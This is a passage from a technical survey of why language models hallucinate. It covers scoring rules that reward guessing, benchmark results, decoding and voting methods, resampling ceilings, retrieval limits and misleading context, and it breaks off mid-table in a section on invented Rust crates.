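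A separate line of theoretical work concerns how often a generator must err in the long run. An adversary picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of strings, from a collection that the algorithm knows, and reveals its strings one by one. After each one, the algorithm must output a string from the language that the adversary has not yet shown. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if the collection is countable, meaning that its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, an algorithm can stop making errors after a finite time. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies uncountable collections and measures the share of steps at which the output is wrong. For any rate above zero, up to 100%, it constructs a collection for which that is the lowest rate an algorithm can achieve. For one collection, the adversary can keep any given algorithm from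 ever producing a correct string.

The algorithm in this model cannot abstain, because it has to output a string at every step. The results are also weak evidence about the error rates of real systems. The languages that computer programs can recognise form a countable collection, so an algorithm needs to make only finitely many errors on them, though the last error may come after a very long time. Any unseen string of the language also counts as correct, and producing one is much easier than answering a particular question. An algorithm can even keep its error rate low by repeating one safe string, although Panigrahi and colleagues find the same range of unavoidable error rates when they forbid repetition.

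### Teaching a model unfamiliar facts

Developers can try to fill the gaps by fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks. However, according to Kalai and colleagues' summary of a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, this can reduce hallucinations at first and later increase them.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) repeats the test with a control. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of questions it could already answer and questions it could not, and tracked its accuracy on a held-out set. During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and held-out accuracy rose to 93%. As it began to learn the new facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. In the control, which left out the new facts, held-out accuracy stayed stable. This shows that the new facts caused the drop, rather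 than fine-tuning in general.

A loss of that size could outweigh the gain. If accuracy fell by 15 points on the 800 questions the assistant now answers correctly, it would make 120 new errors, more than the 90 caused by the missing facts. The actual loss will depend on how many new facts developers add and how long they train the model on them.

The damage has at least two explanations. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier work found that fine-tuned models tend to answer unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar examples were answered in their training data. If those examples always came with a confident answer, the model learns to give one. Other researchers found that the names in newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. The paper's own remedy, KnownPatch, reduces the tendency to hallucinate by adding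 a small number of familiar facts late in training. This is simpler than filtering out every unfamiliar fact, and it lets the developer keep the new facts.

### Tests that reward guessing

Training cannot supply every fact, but it can teach a model to abstain, though this usually makes the model less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to teach abstention because most tests give no credit for it. When a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstention and one gave partial credit.

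When the assistant from earlier declined 100 questions, it avoided 60 errors but lost 40 correct answers, so its accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would place it lower.

Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. If t is the confidence above which a model should answer, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident can expect

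0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

points if it answers, so abstaining is better. At 80% confidence it can expect 0.2 points and should answer. Under this rule the assistant scores 200 if it answers everything and 340 if it declines the 100 questions.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of this work in *Nature*, tests a simple check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. When the question didn't state a scoring rule, the check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so it would lower a model's place in an accuracy ranking. When the question stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers, although at a penalty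 of zero the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

The argument proves that guessing maximises accuracy, and accuracy rankings sometimes favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors. It is unknown how much of today's guessing comes from these incentives. The experiment changed the instructions and added a check but did not retrain any model, so it can't show that better tests would lead developers to build models that guess less.

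### Error rates without retrieval in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the original version, which uses 6,000 questions to test what a model can recall about 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, and abstentions count as zero.

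Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025 only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 44. Training probably accounts for much of this gain, but the leading models also reason at length before they answer, so part of it may come from the generation procedure.

A model with high accuracy can still give many wrong answers. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a score of only 20, where the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GPT-5.5 must therefore have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and left only about 6% without a full answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had lower accuracy but the highest score, 33.

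The same contrast appears among newer models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026. This version drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The table compares the most accurate model with the highest-scoring one. Most of the figures are approximate values calculated from the published results.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
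|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Abstained or partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 recalls more, but Gemini 4 Carbon makes less than a quarter as many errors. Which model scores better depends on the penalty for errors, and the gap is very large at a penalty of 3. However, the last row applies that penalty to existing answers, and either model might abstain more if the question stated the penalty.

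Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct. For Claude Fable 5.1 this works out to about 69%, although only 22% of all its answers are wrong. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. A model that can answer almost nothing correctly can still reach a rate that low by declining nearly every question.

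These differences affect what the other layers have to do. Out of 1,000 such questions, Claude Fable 5.1 answers about 220 incorrectly, leaving those errors for a detector to find. Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 50 incorrectly and does not fully answer about 370 others, for which retrieval might supply the missing fact.

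## What the generation procedure can and cannot remove

Of the 200 wrong answers in the invented breakdown, 50 concern facts that the model can state correctly but got wrong in that sample. A better generation procedure can correct many of these without new training or documents. It can do little about the 90 errors from facts the model never learned, because without outside information it can only choose among the answers the trained model already produces or make some of them more likely.

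A language model gives almost every possible text a nonzero probability, so in principle it can produce almost any answer. In practice, if the right name comes up once in a billion draws and nothing identifies it as correct, the system can return it only by luck.

### Changing the odds of the next token

Suppose the model answers the port authority question with "Pereira" 60% of the time and "Halvorsen" 40% of the time, and each name is a single token. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises Pereira's share to 69%, and the greedy rule raises it to 100%. If the starting percentages are reversed, these changes cut Pereira's share from 40% to 31% and then to zero. A lower temperature therefore reduces errors when the right token is already the most likely one, and increases them otherwise.

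The greedy rule can also miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose "Pereira" has a probability of 0.4 and the token "Hal" has a probability of 0.6, but "Hal" is equally likely to continue as "Halvorsen" or "Halstead". The greedy rule picks "Hal" and produces a name with a total probability of only 0.3.

Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step and rescales the rest. A developer can use it to restrict the answer to a valid date or an entry on a list. If the answer must come from a list of the port's past and present directors, the model can't invent a name, but it can still pick the wrong director, such as Halvorsen.

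A subtler method uses predictions from inside the neural network, which processes each token through a stack of network layers (32 in the smallest LLaMA model). Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, found that predictions of names and dates often keep changing in the last few network layers, while predictions of easy words settle earlier. Their method does the following for each token:

1. It computes the usual probabilities from the final network layer.
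2. It computes probabilities from several earlier network layers in the same way.
3. It picks the earlier network layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones.
4. It divides each token's final probability by its earlier probability and rescales the results to sum to one.

For example, when a model names the capital of Washington state, "Seattle" might have a probability of 0.5 at both depths, while "Olympia" rises from 0.1 to 0.4 (these numbers are invented). The ratios of later to earlier probability are then 1 and 4, so "Olympia" gets 80% of the probability, although "Seattle" was more likely at both depths. Division can also inflate implausible tokens, so the method discards any token with less than a tenth of the most likely token's final probability. Here the cutoff is 0.05, so the method can choose the right answer only if that answer is already fairly likely.

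Chuang and colleagues tested this method on LLaMA models from 2023 with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The smallest model's share of truthful answers rose from 30.4% to 42.1%. The 33-billion-parameter model's share fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but its refusals, which TruthfulQA counts as truthful, also fell, from 38.1% to 8.2%. Its errors therefore rose from 37.5% to 43.6% of all questions, but fell from about 61% to 47% of the questions it answered.

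### Writing out the steps

Reasoning step by step can make a model far more likely to reach the right answer than answering at once, as in the letter-counting example. But if each of five steps is right 95% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right 77% of the time. With 20 such steps, the figure falls to 36%, unless the model corrects some of its mistakes.

Reasoning can derive an answer that never appeared in the training text, but it still works from the question and the weights. The model can work out how long Halvorsen held his job from two dates it has learned, but not who succeeded him if the appointment came after the training text was collected.

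### What a vote converges on

With five independent samples and two possible answers, a majority vote is right whenever at least three samples are. If each sample is right with probability p, that happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

An answer that the model gives with probability p = 0.6 wins a majority of five independent samples about 68% of the time, and one with p = 0.4 wins about 32% of the time. With 101 samples, the figures are about 98% and 2%. Voting acts much like a lower temperature, but on complete answers instead of single tokens.

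When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote with less than half the samples, as long as the wrong samples are split among different answers. Bay and Yearick (2026) measured this in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using 500 competition mathematics problems and 256 attempts at each by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The vote was right on 45% of the problems, although the model got more than half of its attempts right on only 20% of them. The vote stopped improving after about 64 attempts. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, so on nearly half the problems the model produced the right answer but the vote didn't select it.

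The five-sample calculation uses the same p for every question, but real questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 60%. A five-sample vote is right on 99% of the easy half and 16% of the hard half, an average of 58%, so voting makes the system slightly worse.

This is why samples are not independent across a set of questions. In the same example, if the first sample is wrong, the question is probably hard, and the chance that a second sample is right drops from 60% to 37.5%. Bay and Yearick estimated the correlation between attempts at the same problem at 0.40. Nearly all of it came from differences in difficulty, and after they adjusted for these, the correlation between attempts in the same run was about 0.0007. For one model at one setting, then, repeated samples on a given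 question are close to independent. They still come from the same weights, so a vote over them settles on the answer those weights make most likely.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in a second model, Gemma-7B, gained only 1.6 percentage points, because it tends to fail on the same problems. The expected gain would have been 5 points if the two models' failures were independent.

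### Knowledge that ordinary generation leaves unused

A model's weights can contain knowledge that the usual generation procedures don't bring out. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, demonstrate this with a form of constrained decoding. For a question about who owns a Paris Metro station, their system looks up the name of every owner in a knowledge base (a database of facts), whatever they own. It arranges these names in a tree of tokens and lets the model generate only tokens that continue a branch. The list isn't in the model's prompt, and the model's weights don't change.

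They tested this on 19,137 general knowledge questions, some with several right answers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that the model gives. The middle column comes from a control in which the tree contains about 3.6 million names, whatever the question.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Any of 3.6 million names | Candidates for the type of question |
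|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

Part of the gain comes from how the test scores answers. The model ordinarily gives "marble" as the material of the Washington Square Arch, which the test marks wrong because the accepted answer is "Tuckahoe marble". Under the constraint, the model gives the accepted answer. Other changes are real corrections. For example, the model changes its answer for the language of an Indian television series from "Punjabi" to "Hindi".

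The candidate list is also outside information. Without the list specific to the type of question, the larger model loses 10.2 of the 13.7 points it gained. Guessing the most frequent answer to each type of question would score only 5.1, so the model must be using stored knowledge to choose among the candidates. But a short list also makes guessing easier. On a second, more specialised dataset, the score for singers' voice types, of which there are only a few, rose from 0 to 45.3.

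*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found a similar gap by checking the model's lower-ranked answers. On facts from the database DBpedia, Llama-3-8B's top answer was right 17.2% of the time, but the right answer was among its top five 57.9% of the time. Five guesses are more likely to include the right answer than one, so the gap overstates what a better generation procedure could recover.

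*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, because its method has to identify the right answer. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models to each of about 1,700 factual questions, and trained a probe to score candidate answers from the model's internal activations. On 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the candidates. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by 12% relative to greedy decoding. The researchers estimate that a further 40% improvement was out of reach because the right answers never appeared among the samples. Repeated sampling can therefore fail to produce answers that the model has learned.

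### The ceiling on resampling

Many systems draw an answer, run a check on it and draw again if the check fails. Suppose each draw is right with probability p, and the check accepts right answers at rate b and wrong ones at rate a, the false-accept rate. A draw is then both right and accepted with probability pb, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)a. After a rejection the system starts again with the same odds. Whenever an answer finally passes, it is therefore right with probability

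pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

Resampling multiplies the odds that an answer is right by b/a, regardless of the number of draws. If the check accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the expression above reduces to p, so the check doesn't improve accuracy.

More draws do raise the chance that at least one passes. In Iyengar's formula, the probability of returning a right answer within N draws is the ceiling above times 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s = pb + (1 − p)a is the chance that a single draw passes.

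Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, estimated these quantities for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks that come with tests. They classed 58% of the tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts right, and 42% as hard, with 13% right. The tests accepted 25% of wrong programs, and the researchers assumed that they accepted every right one. The ceiling is then 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. For 1,000 tasks, these values give the following results:

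| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 110 | 331 |
| 2 | 644 | 172 | 184 |
| 4 | 688 | 236 | 76 |
| 10 | 714 | 280 | 6 |
| Unlimited | 716 | 284 | 0 |

Resampling turns abstentions into answers, but most of the answers added after the second attempt are wrong. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If an error does twice as much harm, one attempt is best.

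The answers that pass late are also the least reliable. In this example, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. The share of wrong programs among those that pass rises because the easy tasks drop out first; for any single task, it stays the same from one attempt to the next. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts re-examined accepted answers, false accepts were more common on problems that had needed more attempts. Language model judges underestimated the number of false accepts.

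### False accepts in code and mathematics

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on real programs by using the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, a similar collection, as the check. They then ran every accepted program through much larger test suites to see whether it was correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

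Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Several models were so much weaker than GPT-4o that even unlimited resampling could not raise their accuracy to that of a single GPT-4o attempt. When the researchers assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so it partly reflects the poor quality of the tests in these two collections.

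Iyengar repeated the analysis on the same released programs and found that the false-accept rate, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, rises with the strength of the model. On HumanEval it went from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result of Stroebl and colleagues, who report the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 87% of the time, their false-accept rates are 1.5% and 31%, and the tests accept every correct program. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, but only about 4% of the strong one's. The strong model's wrong programs are much more likely to pass the tests, but it produces so few of them that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

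A check can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. Iyengar studied an agent that repairs real software while a second model judges its proposed changes. When the agent had only one attempt per problem, the check lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again after a correct change was rejected. The check may still be worth having if it blocks enough bad changes.

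If the check gives a score, the system can draw a fixed number of answers and return the one with the highest score. Its accuracy is then limited by how often the top-scoring answer is right. In Iyengar's comparison, one scoring method reached 86–93% on a set of mathematics problems, while using model-based judges to accept or reject answers reached about 81%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same scoring method reached about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single call to a judge. An engineer would need to test both methods on a sample of the system's actual questions.

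*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "false positive" in another sense, to mean a solution whose final answer is right but whose reasoning is flawed. Human annotators read Llama and Qwen solutions that an automatic comparison of final answers had marked correct. The gap between the automatic and human scores persisted as the number of samples grew, and flawed solutions were more common on harder problems. Such a solution is an error only if the user relies on the reasoning. The study did not include models trained to reason at length, so its rates may not apply to current systems.

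### When the limit lifts

The ceiling disappears if the check never accepts a wrong answer. With a = 0, the formula gives 1 for any p and b above zero. The main example Stroebl and colleagues give is proof checkers, which verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. The system can keep drawing until a proof passes, which takes 1/(pb) attempts on average. If one attempt in a thousand is a valid proof and the checker accepts every valid proof, the average is about 1,000 attempts.

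Two obstacles remain even then. The checker verifies the proof only against the formal statement, so if the system mistranslates the user's problem, it may return a valid proof of a different statement. Also, p may be too small for any realistic budget. Iyengar collected results from 175 systems on 500 software problems and found 26 problems that no system solved.

A tool can raise p itself. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) proves this for an idealised function whose output the model cannot predict. A model without tools has to guess an m-bit output, with a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of success, or about one in 4.3 billion for 32 bits. A model that can call a program to compute the function gets the output every time. The gap is smaller for ordinary arithmetic, which a model can often work through in writing, but the proof fits facts missing from the weights fairly well, such as the name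 of a director appointed last spring.

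## What context can supply and which errors it adds

Context can supply facts that a model's weights lack. These facts may be recent, like Pereira's appointment last spring, private, like a company's travel rules, or too rare in the training data for the model to have learned them. Retrieval could remove many of the 90 errors that came from facts the model never learned. But it also caused the 40 errors in which the model followed a bad passage.

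In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026), three small models answered 12% of the test questions correctly from memory alone, and 53% to 73% when given passages that contained the answers. A developer with good retrieval can therefore rely less on pretraining to store facts, but the model still has to read the passages well. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this reading ability with questions about invented companies, products and people, so that no model could know the answers from training. Given the relevant passages mixed with irrelevant ones, GPT-5 scored 85% on the Japanese version, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 26%.

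### From documents to an answer

A typical retrieval system works in five steps:

1. **Index.** The system splits its documents into chunks, often a few hundred tokens long. It converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. **Search.** It turns the user's question into a search query, computes an embedding for the query, and scores every chunk by how close the two embeddings are. Many systems add a score for matching keywords.
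3. **Selection.** It keeps the few chunks with the highest scores.
4. **Insertion.** It places these chunks in the context, along with the question and the developer's instructions.
5. **Answer.** The model generates an answer from all of this.

Each step can introduce errors. In the port authority example, indexing might put Pereira's name in one chunk and the name of the port in the next. The search might rank the old press release above the news item because the release's wording is closer to the question. If the news item comes sixth and the system keeps five chunks, the model never receives it. Even if it does, it may still answer "Halvorsen". The search scores measure relevance, so a false passage can score as high as a true one.

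Tables are especially easy to damage. When Itai and colleagues split large tables into chunks and shuffled them, nearly all of the 15 models they tested failed to extract the right data, although every chunk repeated the table's headers. The models often abstained even though all the evidence was in the context. Putting the chunks back in order before inserting them might prevent some of these failures.

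### A limit on search by embeddings

A single embedding per document also limits which sets of documents a search can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a collection of n documents, each with an embedding of d numbers. They require that for every possible set of k documents, some query scores those k above all the others by a margin of at least 2γ. All embeddings have length 1, and the score is the dot product of the query's embedding and the document's. The number of possible sets, written C(n, k), must then satisfy

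C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

The proof compares volumes. If two queries return different sets with this margin, their embeddings must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query embeddings therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. The large ball has (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most that many queries.

With a million documents and a margin γ of 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, an embedding needs at least 12 numbers to make every pair of documents retrievable. It needs at least 425 for every set of 100 and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Web search mostly uses embeddings of fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096. Reducing the margin to 0.01 nearly halves these requirements.

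Real embeddings probably need to be much longer than the theorem requires. To find the best case, the researchers used no text and adjusted the query and document embeddings directly until every pair of documents was retrievable. With 100 documents, this took more than 18 numbers per embedding, although the theorem requires only 4. Extending the measured curve suggests that embeddings of 1,024 numbers would no longer be able to retrieve every pair at about 4 million documents, though this is a long extrapolation from small collections.

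The limit matters most for questions that combine conditions, such as a request for novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand. The port authority question needs only one document, and for single documents the same formula requires just 6 numbers in a collection of a million. But the researchers also built a test to require many different combinations of documents, and leading embedding models failed it even though its questions were as simple as who likes apples. Systems can avoid the limit by using several embeddings per document or a model that reads the question and document together.

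### When the passages are not enough

A system can give a wrong answer because retrieval failed to fetch the evidence or because the model misused evidence it had. Suppose the passages suffice for 80% of questions, and the model errs on 5% of those and on 50% of the rest. The total error rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 4% + 10% = 14%

Questions with missing evidence account for 10 of the 14 percentage points of error. If better search halved the number of these questions, the total error rate would fall to 9.5%. Halving the model's errors on the other questions instead would lower the total only from 14% to 12%. Perfect retrieval would still leave an error rate of 5%.

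Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this split on real questions in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient if it has enough information to support a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The supported answer doesn't have to be true, so a rater can label a context without knowing the right answer. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the rater, its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

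"Sufficient Context: A New Lens on Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems" tested leading models of the time on three sets of questions. In one set, Musique, the passages supplied were insufficient for 55% of the questions. Even with sufficient passages, the models usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions. With insufficient passages, they still answered 35–62% of questions correctly. Some of these answers came from training, some were guesses, and some combined a fragment of a passage with what the model had learned in training. A system that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would lose these correct answers.

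Adding passages also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. Answering more often is desirable when the passages contain the answer, and overall accuracy improved. But the models also answered many questions for which the passages were insufficient, and often got them wrong. Joren and colleagues suggest that any relevant-looking text may make a model more confident. Their abstention figures combine questions with sufficient and insufficient passages, so they don't show how many of the additional answers were wrong.

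Retrieval can add errors even when every passage is true. Suppose an assistant doesn't know the answers to 100 questions. Without retrieval, it declines 80 and gets 20 wrong. If irrelevant passages lead it to decline only 50, and it guesses right on 10 of the other 50, it gets 40 wrong.

To reduce such errors, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence rating and withheld answers with a low combined score. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10%, depending on the model. For Gemma 27B on Musique, adding the sufficiency label made no improvement.

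Models from 2025 abstained more reliably when instructed to do so. Itai and colleagues told models to say they couldn't answer if the evidence was missing. In the English version, Claude Sonnet 4 responded correctly to 97% of 60 questions with inadequate evidence, and GPT-5 to 93%. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 37% of the questions it had enough evidence to answer, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The evidence was absent in 54 of the 60 questions, and only three had contradictory passages, so the test barely measures how well models handle conflicting evidence.

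### Passages that support the wrong answer

The old press release about Halvorsen counts as sufficient context for the port authority question under Joren and colleagues' definition, because it supports a plausible answer. Telling the model to abstain when information is missing is therefore unlikely to help.

Setiawan tested this with three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The questions came from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from more than one document. Each model received the same questions with four different sets of five passages:

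- **Supporting:** all five passages were relevant evidence, with repeats where necessary.
- **Degraded:** three were relevant evidence, and two were distractors that the search had ranked highly but that lacked the answer.
- **Missing:** all five were distractors.
- **Misleading:** one passage had the right answer replaced with a wrong one, and four were distractors.

In one misleading passage, "Anne Archer" replaced the name of the singer Tami Lynn. The table shows how often the models answered instead of abstaining, averaged over the models and question sets. An ideal system would answer every question in the first two conditions and none in the last two. The last two columns cover only the 532 of the 1,000 questions for which Setiawan could make a clean replacement.

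| Instruction or check | Supporting | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 91.7% | 91.4% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| Abstain if they lack enough information | 79.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| First reason about whether they have enough | 78.5% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 37.8% |
| Compare the answer with one from memory | 33.4% | 32.9% | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| Compare the passages with the answer from memory | 54.7% | 41.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

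The instruction to abstain worked almost perfectly when the evidence was missing, but the models still answered 41.6% of the questions that came with a misleading passage. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were correct. The instruction also removed 378 answers from the supporting condition, 46% of which had been correct. Asking the models to reason first made little difference.

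The last two rows each add a check based on the model's answer without any passages. The first check abstains if the model is reasonably confident in that answer and it differs from the answer based on the passages. The second uses another model to look for passages that contradict the answer given without them. Both checks block most of the misleading cases, but with supporting passages they also discard 50% and 31%, respectively, of the answers that the model would otherwise get right. Retrieval is most useful when the model's memory is wrong or out of date, but these checks can block the correction. If the model confidently remembers Halvorsen, either check could reject the true news item about Pereira.

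Misleading passages might cause fewer errors in leading models than in these small ones, which Setiawan also compressed to run on a consumer graphics card. But the questions that allowed a clean replacement were easier than the rest, so the study may understate how often small models fail. Setiawan also cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which about a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contained conflicting information. A system could compare sources in such cases, but Setiawan's test didn't allow this because none of the other passages contained the right answer.

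### Wrong drafts in the context

Misleading context can also come from the model itself. When a system prompts a model to improve an answer, the context for the new attempt includes the earlier one.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong drafts affected 11 models in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. They chose problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and collected the failed solutions. Each model then attempted every problem 16 times each with no draft, one wrong draft and two wrong drafts. When they included a draft, they told the model to check it step by step, judge whether it was correct, and then give its own solution.

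The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, HMMT, and 132 questions from GPQA.

| Model | HMMT, no draft | HMMT, one wrong draft | GPQA, no draft | GPQA, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 66.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 58.2% | 35.7% |
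| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 47.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 57.6% | 34.2% |

The open models lost much of their accuracy, and on GPQA a second wrong draft made most of them even worse. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell to 23.3%. The evidence on the leading models is much weaker because the researchers tested them only on sets of 10 to 21 mathematics problems, and on one set GPT-5 did slightly better with a wrong draft than without. The losses would also probably be smaller on a full benchmark, which includes problems that models almost always solve.

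Cheng and colleagues tested how the drafts affected later answers in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each solution forms a tree of operations, so the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another measures how similar two solutions are. When the context contained a wrong draft, the models tended to reuse its structure, and their solutions were closer to it than the ones they produced without it.

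Accuracy still fell substantially on every benchmark except MMLU when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and told the model not to copy it. In attempts where the model itself had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models often recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than with no draft. The recovery may be partly a selection effect, because a model that can solve a problem is more likely to spot the mistake in a draft.

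Cleaning up the draft first worked better. One method had the model revise the draft, and another had it plan a solution without seeing the draft and then keep only the draft's useful steps. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on GPQA was 26.7% with an unedited wrong draft and no instruction to check it. Accuracy rose to 33.3% after revision and 43.7% after filtering, compared with 47.0% when the model had no draft. Each method at least doubled the amount of computation. Fine-tuning the same model to start over after finding a mistake also recovered some of the lost accuracy, but made it benefit less from correct drafts.

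These results matter for resampling because the ceiling described earlier assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and a quarter of wrong ones. At GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the HMMT problems, 85% of the fresh attempts that pass would be right, but only 51% would be if each attempt followed a wrong draft. Cheng and colleagues also found that this model's accuracy declined as it repeatedly revised its own answers, while a vote over independent samples became steadily more accurate.

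### When a self-check helps more than retrieval

Asking a model to check its work can still help, and in one study it did better than retrieval. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) studied code in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. Across six models, 22% of the 48,494 crate references in the generated code did not match any known crate.

The researchers tried two remedies on three open models. For retrieval, they indexed the names and descriptions of the 10,000 most downloaded crates and inserted the five most relevant to each task. They also supplied a list of commonly misused names from Rust's standard library, which needs no external crate. For self-refinement, they had the model check the crate names in its own code. If it judged a name to be invented, it rewrote the code with an instruction to avoid that name, up to three times.

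| Method | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | OpenCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.9% | 19.3% | 20.1% |
| Retrieval | 20.0% | 18.3% | 20.4% |
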